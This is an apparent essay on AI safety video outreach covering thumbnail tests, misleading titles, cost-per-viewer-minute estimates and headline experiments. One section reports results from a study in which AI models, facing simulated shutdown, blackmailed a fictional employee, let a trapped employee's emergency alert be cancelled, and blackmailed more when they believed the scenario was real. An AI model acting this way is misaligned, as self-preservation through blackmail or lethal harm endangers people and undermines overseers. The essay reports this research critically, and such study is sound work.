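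Each test runs for about six hours. YouTube updates the figures only about every half-hour, and the team found that results often change meaningfully between the third and sixth hours, then tend to settle. The team drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. When a video gets too few views for a useful test, the team sometimes stops testing and leaves the best thumbnail up while YouTube's system looks for an audience.

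The team says it is hard to predict which thumbnails will do well. It once tested thumbnails before launch with paid advertisements, but the results did not match what happened later. It believes that the winning thumbnails for two of its three videos, and perhaps all three, were made after launch. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the variants were made after launch, so most of the winners would be too, even if the team had learned nothing from the early tests.

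The team found that big text works and that graphs are "surprisingly strong", which does not fit the clickbait stereotype of a shocked face beside a lurid word. Floyd's face helps, but not always, and the team gives its winning MechaHitler thumbnail as an example. Quoting an enthusiastic comment on the thumbnail sometimes works, perhaps only when the comment is very specific. Messinger had already written in her retrospective that "grabby words" such as "dark reign" do not necessarily do better, and that a title can make people curious without withholding something.

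The graphs' success is encouraging for anyone who worries that doing well on YouTube requires exaggeration, since a graph can be both striking and accurate. The team shared its data on the third video's thumbnails, but it doesn't say in the post itself whether graphs brought 5% more watch time or 50%.

The channel's packaging still uses emotional language. On 80,000 Hours' *Our videos*, the team calls superhuman AI within a few years "frighteningly plausible". It says the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is simpler than people would expect, adding "That's why it's scary." But it turned the book's title into a question, "If anyone builds it, does everyone die?", which suits a team that does not agree with everything in the book.

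### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that changing "blackmail" to "murder" turned Spartz's flop into a hit, which seems to suggest the opposite, but he probably changed more than one word. His source list for the video, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, probably preserves the earlier title. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page that tracks the channel, lists the video as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". The new title also adds "It Begins" and "Literally" and no longer mentions a victim. Any of these changes could have helped.

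The video itself probably stayed the same, because the list of references under the "blackmail" title already includes the narrator's statement, 16 seconds in, that a model "literally" tried to murder an employee. That makes the case fairly clean evidence that packaging affects views. Although different people saw the two versions at different times, and other causes may have contributed to the rise, the difference between a flop and ten million views is too large to dismiss. It also counts against a belief common among creators, which a commenter raised with Messinger, that YouTube limits the reach of videos that mention killing.

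The experiment behind the video comes from a 2025 Anthropic report on what the company called agentic misalignment. According to a summary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, researchers tested 16 leading language models from several companies in simulated corporate environments. They told each model that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent, and gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, along with the company's email archive and tools for sending messages and running commands. They wanted to see what a model would do if misconduct were the way to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown.

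In the transcript of Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), the narrator gives figures from two tests of AI models. In the blackmail test, emails revealed that an employee named Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude and Google's Gemini threatened to expose him in over 95% of runs, and other models did so in around 80%. In a more extreme test, an employee who had scheduled the shutdown was trapped in a server room with rising heat and falling oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cancelled it more than half the time, and some other models did so more than 90% of the time.

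"Murder" in the new title is defensible as a description of what the models did within the simulation. The Lawfare summary uses the word too, but describes the models as willing to attempt it. "Literally" is misleading because the server room and the person in it existed only in the simulation. Someone who sees only the title will reasonably conclude that an AI system tried to kill a real person.

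Spartz could answer that whether something counts as an attempt depends on what the one making it believes. Someone who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun, thinking it is loaded, can be guilty of attempted murder. This argument has some merit. The narrator reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55% of cases when it took the scenario to be real and 6.5% when it took it to be a test. But those figures come from the blackmail test, and the narrator gives no such breakdown for the server room scenario, which the title's claim depends on.

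The older title, which Spartz replaced with a more alarming one, was also inaccurate. It said that an AI had blackmailed "a researcher", but the target was a fictional employee.

The video only partly corrects the impression. After about 40 seconds, the narrator calls the experiment a "sting operation" in which researchers "set up a scenario", and near the end he mentions "a safe and controlled setting". He invites viewers to check the prompts and run the code themselves. But he never says that the company, the emails and Kyle Johnson were made up. He says the models "uncovered" the affair, though the researchers had planted it in the archive. He also presents the separate tests as one sequence of events, saying that after the blackmail "what happened next was far worse".

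He also insists that the researchers did not bias the models "in any way" because the prompts were "totally neutral". Even with neutral prompts, the situation was not neutral, because the researchers built it so that harming someone would serve the model's goal. That is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The narrator does report that blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37% when the researchers told Claude Opus not to use personal affairs as leverage, which complicates the story.

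Spartz matched about 25 statements in the video to references by timestamp, though his list does not support one of the video's claims. The narrator says that "the godfathers of AI" endorsed the results, but the only entries for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers usually called that, are talks that the list dates to 2024, before the experiment took place.

There is one public record of how a viewer took all this in. The streamer Asmongold reacted to the video as he played it to his audience, and the recording circulated as Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*. He said early on that this was "actually happening now", and kept talking that way after the narrator had described the experimental set-up. But when the narrator asked why every major model behaved like this, Asmongold worked out before hearing the answer that a system with almost any goal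 has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone shuts it off. So he missed that the victim was invented, but grasped the idea that AI safety researchers most want people to understand. He is one viewer, and an entertainer with a reason to play up his reactions, but his case shows that someone can be misled by a video's framing and still come away with the correct lesson.

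Spartz compared a title about blackmail with a title about murder. His account doesn't mention trying an accurate title about the same frightening scene, such as "AI Left a Trapped Man to Die in a Safety Test", which might have done just as well. His experience is evidence that a more shocking crime draws more viewers, but not that a title has to mislead. He seems to have concluded that the formula worked, since a Species video from March 2026 is titled "It Begins: An AI Tried to Escape The Lab".

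### How much the tests can settle

YouTube's testing tool runs a randomised experiment. The versions run side by side, so a news story or a mention by a bigger channel affects them all alike. A version that wins on watch time has kept people watching as well as getting them to click. On the narrow question of which thumbnail holds more attention, this is much better evidence than a creator's memory.

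The results apply to the people who were watching during the test. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, early impressions tend to come from people who already know a channel, and later ones include more people who have never watched it. A test in the first six hours therefore mostly measures how people who already know the channel react. Early view counts can also be a poor guide to later ones. The MechaHitler video had about 9,800 views after eleven and a half hours, compared with 7,000 for the AI 2027 video at the same age. By December, the MechaHitler video had less than a third as many views as the AI 2027 video.

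Even when a test runs its full course, YouTube often reports that the options "performed same" or that the result is inconclusive. Stopping after six hours, or sooner for a weak thumbnail, makes chance more important. Suppose that a team tries 30 thumbnails that are in fact equally good. Each gets 10,000 impressions and has a true click-through rate of 5%. The typical chance error in each measured rate is

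√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

On average, the best of the 30 thumbnails will score about two standard errors above the true rate, at roughly 5.45%, so it will look 9% better than the typical one purely by luck.

Checking results repeatedly also makes false positives more likely. If a team compares two identical thumbnails once, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. If it checks ten times as the data come in and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will make that mistake about one time in five.

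None of this matters much for running a channel. If two thumbnails are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the channel picks, and leaving a bad one up for two weeks to be sure it is bad would waste the days when a video gets most of its attention. It becomes a problem when people draw general lessons from these quick decisions. The claim that "graphs are surprisingly strong" may be true, but it rests on a series of short tests for three videos on one channel, and nobody designed those tests to compare graphs with other images.

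Other changes made during the same period can also affect the results. Messinger noticed that the click-through rate of the AI 2027 video rose over time and concluded that YouTube was finding people who liked it more than the first viewers did, many of whom came from the newsletter. But the team was also replacing thumbnails during that time to raise the click-through rate.

People also report their successes more readily than their failures. Spartz told creators about one title change that worked, but to judge how often such changes work, we would need to know how many others did nothing. 80,000 Hours is more forthcoming and mentions the failed advertising test and a quoted comment that did badly. Both accounts, however, come from channels that became popular. Someone who used the same methods and got 900 views has little reason to write a retrospective and is unlikely to be invited to give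 a talk.

The tool's main limitation is that it measures only watch time, which better statistics would not fix. After the retrospective came out, a reader who works on evaluating animal charities asked Messinger what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know if it had succeeded. She answered that the team had not yet worked out an end metric, "so we don't know how much impact we're having". She also had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what viewers did, and her estimates of what an hour of viewing is worth varied a hundredfold. The team made the next steps clearer in its video about the book and built a new web page for people who want to do something, so it could at least count how many viewers go there.

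YouTube's tool also doesn't measure what people believe after seeing a title and scrolling past, though they far outnumber viewers. With click-through rates in YouTube's usual range of 2 to 10%, ten million views would take 100 to 500 million impressions. These figures are rough, because some people would have seen the Species title more than once and others would have reached the video by other routes. But most times someone saw the words "An AI Literally Attempted Murder", they did not go on to hear, 40 seconds into the video, that it was an experiment.

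## Estimates of what a dollar of AI safety video buys

YouTube's thumbnail tests can't tell a donor which channel to fund. Channels differ in cost, video length, audience and message, and a view of one may be worth far more than a view of another. Donors in global health compare programs using common measures, such as the cost of adding a year of healthy life. Abramovitch and Austin (2025) proposed a similar measure for AI safety video in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*.

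Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and Austin Chen helps run it. They called their work an early step towards a "GiveWell for AI safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change assumptions they disagree with. Within days, creators they had ranked were correcting the data in the comments on their post, and other readers were questioning the unit of measurement.

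### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give plain viewer minutes. Qa, the audience term, is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and rises for viewers with more influence, money or ability. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested up to a billion for a video whose only viewer was the US president.

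Qf measures fidelity relative to the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Someone who would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles scores that video at 1/4. The score covers both how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Qm measures alignment, or how close the message is to what the scorer most wants viewers to hear, and runs from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants people to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give the call to pause 0.5.

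Abramovitch wrote a script to collect each video's views and length, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of it. He used creators' own data when they sent it to him. The 33% assumption was a good guess for long, well-made videos, falling between the retention figures for the two AI in Context videos, but it was too high for podcasts. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI interviews and documentaries, reported that his most-viewed podcasts averaged 12% retention.

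Abramovitch counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors from the total. The interview podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, so he divided its minutes by the remaining $250,000, which tripled its score. A channel that covered all its costs would have an infinite score under this method, and Abramovitch admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks my formulas".

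Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar. The best were Cognitive Revolution and Drew Spartz's Species, both of which earn money from their content, and well-produced videos of five to 30 minutes. Abramovitch estimated that YouTube charges advertisers about three cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which costs $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, buys about the same. Paying people the world's average wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

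The gap between 8 and 150 is smaller than it looks, because the higher figure includes quality weights and the lower one doesn't. Cognitive Revolution's three weights multiply to about 2.4, so a channel with that weight needs only 60 to 125 unweighted minutes per dollar to score 150 to 300, which is still a lot more than 8. The gap also depends on the reference video. A reader of the newsletter version by Austin and Abramovitch proposed using Anthropic's videos instead of Miles's, which sit at the top of the range. That would multiply every channel's score by the same amount without changing the price of advertising. Chen said he had more confidence in the ranking than in what one QAVM is worth.

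### Robert Miles, from 379 to 5,747

Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had earned 31.6 million viewer minutes and cost $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. He set Qa at 12, the highest on the list. Qf is 1 by definition, and the sheet's total of 12 implies that Qm is 1 as well. The channel therefore scores

31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 / $1 million ≈ 379 QAVM per dollar

Miles then commented that YouTube's data showed 773,130 hours of watch time on his channel, or 46.4 million minutes. The count also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, which he estimated at another 97.3 million minutes using Abramovitch's script. He didn't think he had ever received as much as $1 million, and he found only about $300,000 in grants using an AI research tool.

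| | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| YouTube's data for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| With Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| With Computerphile, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The last row is too generous. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up, and Abramovitch counted unpaid time for everybody else. Computerphile must also have spent money making its videos, which the cost should include. On the other hand, some of the grant money went to other projects that Miles started or supported. A figure between 557 and 1,724 seems fair if the audience weight of 12 is right.

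That weight matters more than any of the corrections. If the US president counts as much as a billion ordinary people, one minute of his viewing is worth 1 billion QAVM, over two and a half times the 379 million that Abramovitch credited to Miles's whole career. The formula can make almost any channel look good if one important person watches it.

### Rational Animations and the audience weight

Rational Animations makes animated films about AI risk and related subjects. Abramovitch first added up its known grants and got about $3.5 million, but the channel told him it had spent $4,395,132, more than all the others on his list combined. It had the most views on the list but ranked eighth, with or without the quality weights.

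Miles and Rational Animations look much closer in views per dollar than in the adjusted ranking. Michael Dickens, a commenter who recalculated the whole table, got 7 views per dollar for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. Much of the gap in the adjusted ranking comes from the audience weights, which were 12 for Miles and 4 for Rational Animations.

Abramovitch chose the 12 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Essentially all of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue with many visitors from the AI safety community, or at a local social evening. He acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety.

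Trazzi thought the weight of 12 was too high. Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few on the list who shows his face, so people remember his name more easily than that of an animation team. The inference is also backwards. The survey of 50 insiders suggests that people in AI safety have usually watched Miles, but the weight depends on the share of his viewers who might go on to do something important, which a survey of insiders can't measure.

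Abramovitch also argued from income. Average output per person is about $86,000 in the United States and $12,000 worldwide, which suggests a weight of about 7 for an average American. Many of Miles's viewers also came from Computerphile and are unusually technical. This is a reasonable case for a high weight if the aim is to recruit researchers. If the aim is to make legislators feel pressure from voters, a computer science student has only one vote, and there is little reason to count Miles's viewers three times as heavily as those of Rational Animations.

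Career changes are better evidence than name recognition. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* credits Miles with dozens of them. If the cost was $1 million, three career changes would come to about $333,000 each and three dozen to about $28,000 each. Either could be a good price for a researcher. But nobody has made the same count for Rational Animations, and a viewer who first saw Miles ten years ago has had much longer to finish a degree and find a job than a more recent viewer.

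### Trazzi's TikTok clips

The angriest dispute was over short-form video. In August 2025, Trazzi asked for money to post one to three clips a day, mostly cut from other people's interviews with figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. Manifund's *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions* gives his expected cost as about $4 per thousand views at $2,000 a week, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok ads. He got about five million views in the first four weeks, and his following grew from 2,000 to 18,000.

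Abramovitch had criticised the grant on that page a month before he ranked the clips. He doubted that reposting clips deserved a $100,000 salary, and believed that students or people in poorer countries could do it for a quarter or a fifth of that. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day looking for clips and two or three more editing. Spartz supported Trazzi, saying that a video 10% better than its rivals may get ten times as many views. Abramovitch later said he had planned the cost-effectiveness project before the grant request appeared and had not set the weights to make Trazzi look bad. Trazzi had an interest in the outcome, as did Chen, who had put a small sum into his grant.

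The published sheet gave the TikTok channel 18 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, with a total quality weight of 0.1. Trazzi objected that the sheet's count of viewer minutes was ten times too low, and that the grant had paid for four weeks at $2,000 each, so the cost was $8,000 instead of $24,000. With his corrections, he got 389 QAVM per dollar.

Trazzi seems to have mislabelled both numbers, as 18 and 389 appear to be plain minutes per dollar, before any quality weight. At a cost of $24,000, 18 minutes per dollar comes to 432,000 minutes, about a tenth of the 4.15 million he later reported for the channel, as he had complained. Abramovitch still counted Trazzi's unpaid weeks, which brought the cost to $26,000 for 13 weeks of posting. Trazzi did not dispute this and recalculated the minutes per dollar as 160.

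| | Minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weight (0.1) | With Trazzi's weight (about 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published sheet | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Correct minutes, $26,000 cost | 160 | 16 | 160 |

The same clips can therefore score from 1.8 to 389. The minutes were a factual error, and the two men more or less settled their disagreement about how to calculate the cost, but the weights are still a matter of opinion. In the bottom row, the weights determine whether the clips do about twice as well as buying advertisements or rank among the good channels.

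Trazzi first scored his clips' fidelity at 0.9. Neel Nanda said he struggled to imagine anything on TikTok scoring that high, because most people there are idly scrolling and would not properly engage with large parts of a video. Trazzi halved the score to 0.45, partly because Abramovitch had given Cognitive Revolution only 0.5. Trazzi did have some evidence of engagement. TikTok reported that 15.5% of the 1.4 million people who saw his most popular clip watched all of it, and about 11,000 people followed the channel. Six of his ten most-viewed clips ran for more than a minute. His audience was also older than the TikTok stereotype, with 88% over 25.

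The clips were not all about safety, though. Trazzi posted some just because they showed that AI was a big deal, hoping that viewers would come across the warnings later. One of these, which got 600,000 views, showed Altman explaining that a court could obtain people's ChatGPT logs. Another commenter pointed out that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on safety and that none asked viewers to do anything.

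### Whether every minute is worth the same

Jeff Kaufman raised a more basic objection, that the formula makes value proportional to time. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, because a speaker says the most important things first. Measured in viewer minutes, the hour-long option scores higher, at 240 million to 200 million. He thought the finding that short-form did badly followed from the choice of unit alone, without any data about short-form.

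Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's example, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. If he were indifferent at 5 million, an hour would be worth 20 times as much to him as two minutes, compared with 30 times if value were proportional to time. He thought the two figures were close enough. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first, and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes watched. By that measure, an hour is worth about six times as much as two minutes, and it would take 17 million people watching for an hour to match Kaufman's 100 million.

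Abramovitch asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. Matt Brooks, another commenter, replied that basically nobody acts because of any single video, even a good half-hour one. He thought short clips were valuable because they make the idea familiar and lead the platform to show the viewer more on the subject. He added that many people who watch a long podcast about AI risk are already convinced.

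Spartz proposed judging creators' influence over their audiences by what advertisers pay per thousand views (the CPM). Higher rates for some kinds of content suggest that those creators have more influence. His longest video, at 40 minutes, earned about $7 per thousand views, and his shortest, at 10 minutes, earned about $4. He said short-form views are worth 10 to 100 times less than long-form ones.

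These prices support both sides. The longer of Spartz's two videos was four times the length of the other but brought in only 1.75 times the money, so it earned less than half as much per minute. Two videos are a small sample, but the result is far from the proportionality that Abramovitch assumed. Comparing long-form with short-form video points the other way. Someone who watches a third of a ten-minute video watches for about four and a half times as long as the 45 or so seconds that Trazzi's clips averaged, and advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much for the longer view. They apparently value a minute in a scrolling feed at between a twentieth and half of a minute on ordinary YouTube. That fits Nanda's worry about idle scrolling better than Kaufman's idea that the first minutes are the valuable ones.

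But advertisers pay to reach people who will buy things. Abramovitch himself said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, and most advertisers would choose the developer.

The estimates also depend on how paid views are counted. Abramovitch counted them like any others, arguing that the cost already included the advertising. Trazzi replied that this makes the score of a podcast with few organic views little more than a measure of YouTube advertising prices. Nanda would be "pretty shocked" if people reached by advertisements were as valuable as people who had chosen to watch. Chen agreed that they were worth less by default and said the question was how much less, though he thought advertisements might work well for introducing new people to the subject.

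### Views, minutes and actions

Dickens reran the ranking using views per dollar, and Trazzi's clips came first at 217, followed by AI in Context at 36 and Species at 35. When he ranked by the geometric mean of views and minutes per dollar, the clips fell to fifth, but he did this before Trazzi had corrected the minutes. The correction gives the clips about nine times as many minutes per dollar, which roughly triples their combined score and puts them first on that measure too.

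Advertising prices can go on the same two scales. The table uses Messinger's costs and watch hours for the two AI in Context videos.

| | Views per dollar | Viewer minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips ($26,000 cost) | about 200 | 160 |
| TikTok advertisements | 67 to 200 | not given |
| AI 2027 video | 56 | 525 |
| YouTube advertisements | 33 | 8 |
| MechaHitler video | 16 | 145 |
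| Robert Miles, original estimate | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | not given |

A donor who wants views should mostly buy advertisements. YouTube advertising gets more views per dollar than Miles, Rational Animations or the MechaHitler video, and the clips do no better than cheap TikTok advertising. But every channel with a figure gets more minutes watched per dollar than YouTube advertising, and a hit like the AI 2027 video gets more than 60 times as many. Such hits are hard to repeat. The September estimate for AI in Context was based on that video alone, and the channel's next video got about a quarter as many minutes per dollar.

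The same choice determines whether a misleading title looks worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the misleading title gets more views than the plain one and the same number of viewer minutes. It does worse only when fidelity is counted, and the fidelity score is a guess. QAVM also leaves out any loss of trust in other communicators and whatever people conclude from titles they scroll past. Spartz's channel ranked near the top without Abramovitch having to consider either effect.

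One commenter compared QAVMs to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out. Bednets matter because they prevent malaria, and the charity can check whether they do. The QAVM formula does not specify what viewer minutes must lead to in order to matter.

Trazzi proposed counting what viewers do. He cited *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. It led to at least 2,000 emails from no more than 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi had heard from people involved that a ControlAI collaboration with Rational Animations led to far fewer emails, though it got 1.4 million views. He thought this was because the smaller channel had made its whole video about sending the email.

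Trazzi's revised formula drops length and multiplies views by the three quality weights and by the share of viewers who complete the action. It suits a campaign well, but it gives zero to any video without a call to action, even one that sets a viewer on the way to a new career five years later. Trazzi acknowledged this, calling the measure perhaps a bit short-sighted. Of all the tests here, it also favors attention-optimized tactics the most, since the winning video has a pure clickbait title. The title roughly fits the video, which shows viewers how to send the email in 17 seconds, though the part about stopping AI from killing them is an exaggeration.

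The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed counting changed minds, a measure between watching and acting. His group surveys people before and after they see an article or video, and on average 22% come to see AI as an existential risk and still do so later. He estimated that the group's work had changed about 1.8 million minds and had bought 254 minutes of attention per dollar, mostly in newspapers and magazines. That would put traditional media level with many of the YouTube channels. But the readership figures come mostly from circulation, which includes many people who never read the article about AI, and he said they might be too high.

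80,000 Hours, which has the most detailed data of any of these groups, had not settled on an end metric, but Messinger estimated that an hour spent watching its videos was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach and are probably less absorbed, but they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours some other way. The AI 2027 video cost $0.11 per watch hour, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between about $0.33 and $33. For the MechaHitler video, at $0.39 per watch hour, the range is about $1.17 to $117. Messinger said that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the low end for 80,000 Hours' programmes. That is a good reason for it to keep making videos, but the range is too wide to help it decide what kind to make or how sensational the titles should be.

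### What became of the estimate

Abramovitch said his figures should not cause large shifts in funding, and that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas donors need to know what the next dollar will do. Mox nevertheless used a version of them to pitch a three-month fellowship for 20 new video creators, saying that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes. That figure leaves out the quality weights and comes from channels that had already found an audience. Most new channels never find one, and the ranking included no channels that had closed down after a few hundred views.

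A student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for $14,800 on Manifund to gather better evidence for setting the quality weights. The plan was to hold eight screenings for ten people each and record what they understood and what they wanted to follow up. Three paid raters would score about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring guide for accuracy. This would be the first attempt to connect QAVM to what viewers take in. But 80 people paid $40 an hour to sit in a room in Berkeley would watch much more closely than someone on a phone, so the results would apply better to long videos than to clips.

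Trazzi's documentary about a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind is a harder case for measuring videos by viewer minutes per dollar. According to his final report in the spring of 2026, it got 87,000 views and 2,600 watch hours for $13,500 in contractors' fees. That is under 12 viewer minutes per dollar, hardly better than advertising, and it doesn't count his own time. He still judged the film quite successful. A couple of weeks after it came out, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Friends at the company had sent Trazzi comments on the film, and he assumed that staff had watched it and that this had put pressure on Hassabis or prompted a journalist to ask him about a pause.

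The evidence for that is thin, since the strike had already raised the same question with the company. But if Trazzi is right, the film was worth far more than its watch time, and QAVM can reflect this only through the audience weight. To reach 150 QAVM per dollar, even with maximum scores for fidelity and message, the film would need an average audience weight of about 13. If 100 DeepMind employees watched it and everyone else had a weight of 2, each employee would need a weight of nearly 10,000.

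## Experiments on clickbait, negative headlines and trust

Neither viewer minutes nor YouTube's tests can measure how a title affects trust. News researchers have run controlled experiments on both clicks and trust, almost none of them about AI. People who say that clickbait damages credibility may mean that readers doubt the story under the headline, distrust its publisher, or lose faith in a whole field, such as journalism or AI safety research. A headline can have one of these effects without the others, and all three are separate from whether people click.

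### Upworthy's headline tests

Much of the evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that promoted socially worthwhile stories with teasing headlines. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story and chose the most promising few to test. When a visitor opened any article, software picked one of the competing versions at random and showed it in a sidebar, so any difference in clicks too large to be chance comes from how the story was presented. The company later gave academics its records of more than 32,000 tests.

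*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and over 205 million impressions. On average, 1.39% of impressions led to a click. The study used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words, and the most common negative ones were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word raises the average rate to about 1.42%, which is 320 extra clicks per million impressions.

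The effect is small but well established. The team fixed its hypotheses and methods using a small part of the archive before it received the rest. According to *A new take on an old adage*, an article from LMU Munich, where one of the researchers works, a second team submitted almost identical results from the same data in the same week, and the two groups merged their papers. Matias (2024), who helps run the archive, later reported that 22% of the tests had probably failed to randomize headlines properly, most likely because a web cache showed everyone the same version for a while. Robertson and colleagues reran the analysis without those tests and got nearly the same numbers.

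Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but such words slightly reduced them. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Upworthy's readers had chosen a site that marketed itself as positive, so they may have been unusually keen to avoid frightening stories. The researchers also suggest that fear and anger affect what people share in public more than what they read in private. Still, the result counts against Drew Spartz's view that fear is the emotion to aim for, at least as a general rule about titles.

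Click-through rates differed much more between whole headlines than a single word would account for. In one test, four headlines for the same story about cannabis had click-through rates ranging from 0.58% to 0.94%. Luck accounts for part of that gap, but an editor probably gains more from writing several quite different headlines than from adding a negative word to one.

### Vague titles and plain words

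Upworthy was best known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which leave out something the reader will want to know. One video had a plain caption that gave only the name of its speaker, Zach Wahls, and his subject, family. The founders retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it became an early success, with 17 million views.

Controlled experiments have shown weaker results for curiosity headlines. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine earlier comparisons between curiosity headlines and headlines that summarise the story. Curiosity headlines did worse in three, better in two, and about the same in four. They suspected that the effect depended on how much the headline already gave away. They scored headlines by how concrete their words were, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and compared 8,977 tests.

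When all the headlines in a test were vague, the more concrete ones got more clicks, but when all were concrete, the vaguer ones did better. The model's estimated gain from being more concrete was 0.86% to 0.91% at the vague extreme, and its estimated gain from being vaguer was 1.06% to 1.17% at the concrete extreme. Upworthy's headlines were too concrete far more often than too vague, but that may only show that its readers liked headlines that held something back. In Scacco and Muddiman's *The curiosity effect*, readers of nine local newspaper websites preferred summary headlines.

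The evidence for simple wording is more consistent. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) found that headlines with more common words and a plainer style got more clicks in 7,371 tests at the Washington Post and 22,664 at Upworthy. The correlations were tiny, but on a site with 70 million monthly visitors who each read three stories, a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would mean more than 200,000 extra reads. In a separate experiment, members of the public were better at recognising phrases from simple headlines a few minutes later. This is the easiest result for AI safety communicators to use, because they can drop jargon without claiming anything stronger than they believe.

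When professional writers, many of them journalists, were shown six pairs of headlines from the Post, they picked the winner about three times, no better than chance. 80,000 Hours' team also struggled to predict which thumbnails would win. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) found in *The Language That Drives Engagement* that the headline features recommended by earlier research and industry advice do affect clicks on Upworthy, but not always in the recommended direction.

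### Whether readers believe the story

In *Aggregation, clickbait and their effect on perceptions of journalistic credibility and quality*, Molyneux and Coddington asked 483 American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to read two real news stories, one about a 12-year-old starting at Cornell University and the other about a Rhode Island man who fired corncobs at his neighbour's house from a potato gun. The researchers randomly gave each story a traditional headline or a teasing one, such as "You won't believe what this man shot at his neighbor's house". Readers did not see the publisher's name. They rated statements such as "can be trusted" and "is accurate", and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 5. They scored quality in the same way.

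| Change in score | Credibility | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headline, Cornell story | −0.063 | −0.111 (significant) |
| Clickbait headline, corncob story | −0.050 | −0.090 |
| Badly written text, second experiment | −0.246 (significant) | −0.268 (significant) |

Neither loss of credibility was statistically significant, so chance could have produced both, but the results don't rule out an effect. With about 240 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.11 points either way, so the result for the Cornell story is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.05. Molyneux and Coddington thought a small negative effect was likely and could grow if an outlet became known for such headlines.

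The last row comes from their second experiment, in which 413 people read an article about computer chips. Some got a version with awkward sentences, unexplained technical terms and a jumbled order, which lowered credibility about four times as much as a clickbait headline did. A later experiment, *Here's What to Know About Clickbait* (2020), also found that editing affected readers' judgements more than headline style did. A teasing title alone will probably do little to reduce belief in a careful video.

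These experiments used headlines that withheld information, not headlines that gave false information. With exaggerated headlines, the greater worry is what people remember. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites earlier work showing that a misleading headline can leave a false impression even when the article corrects it, because readers use the headline to organise what follows. If this holds for video, explaining the "murder" experiment after 40 seconds would not fully undo the effect of Spartz's title, even for people who kept watching, and they could remember something false while still trusting the channel completely.

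### From a story to its source and its field

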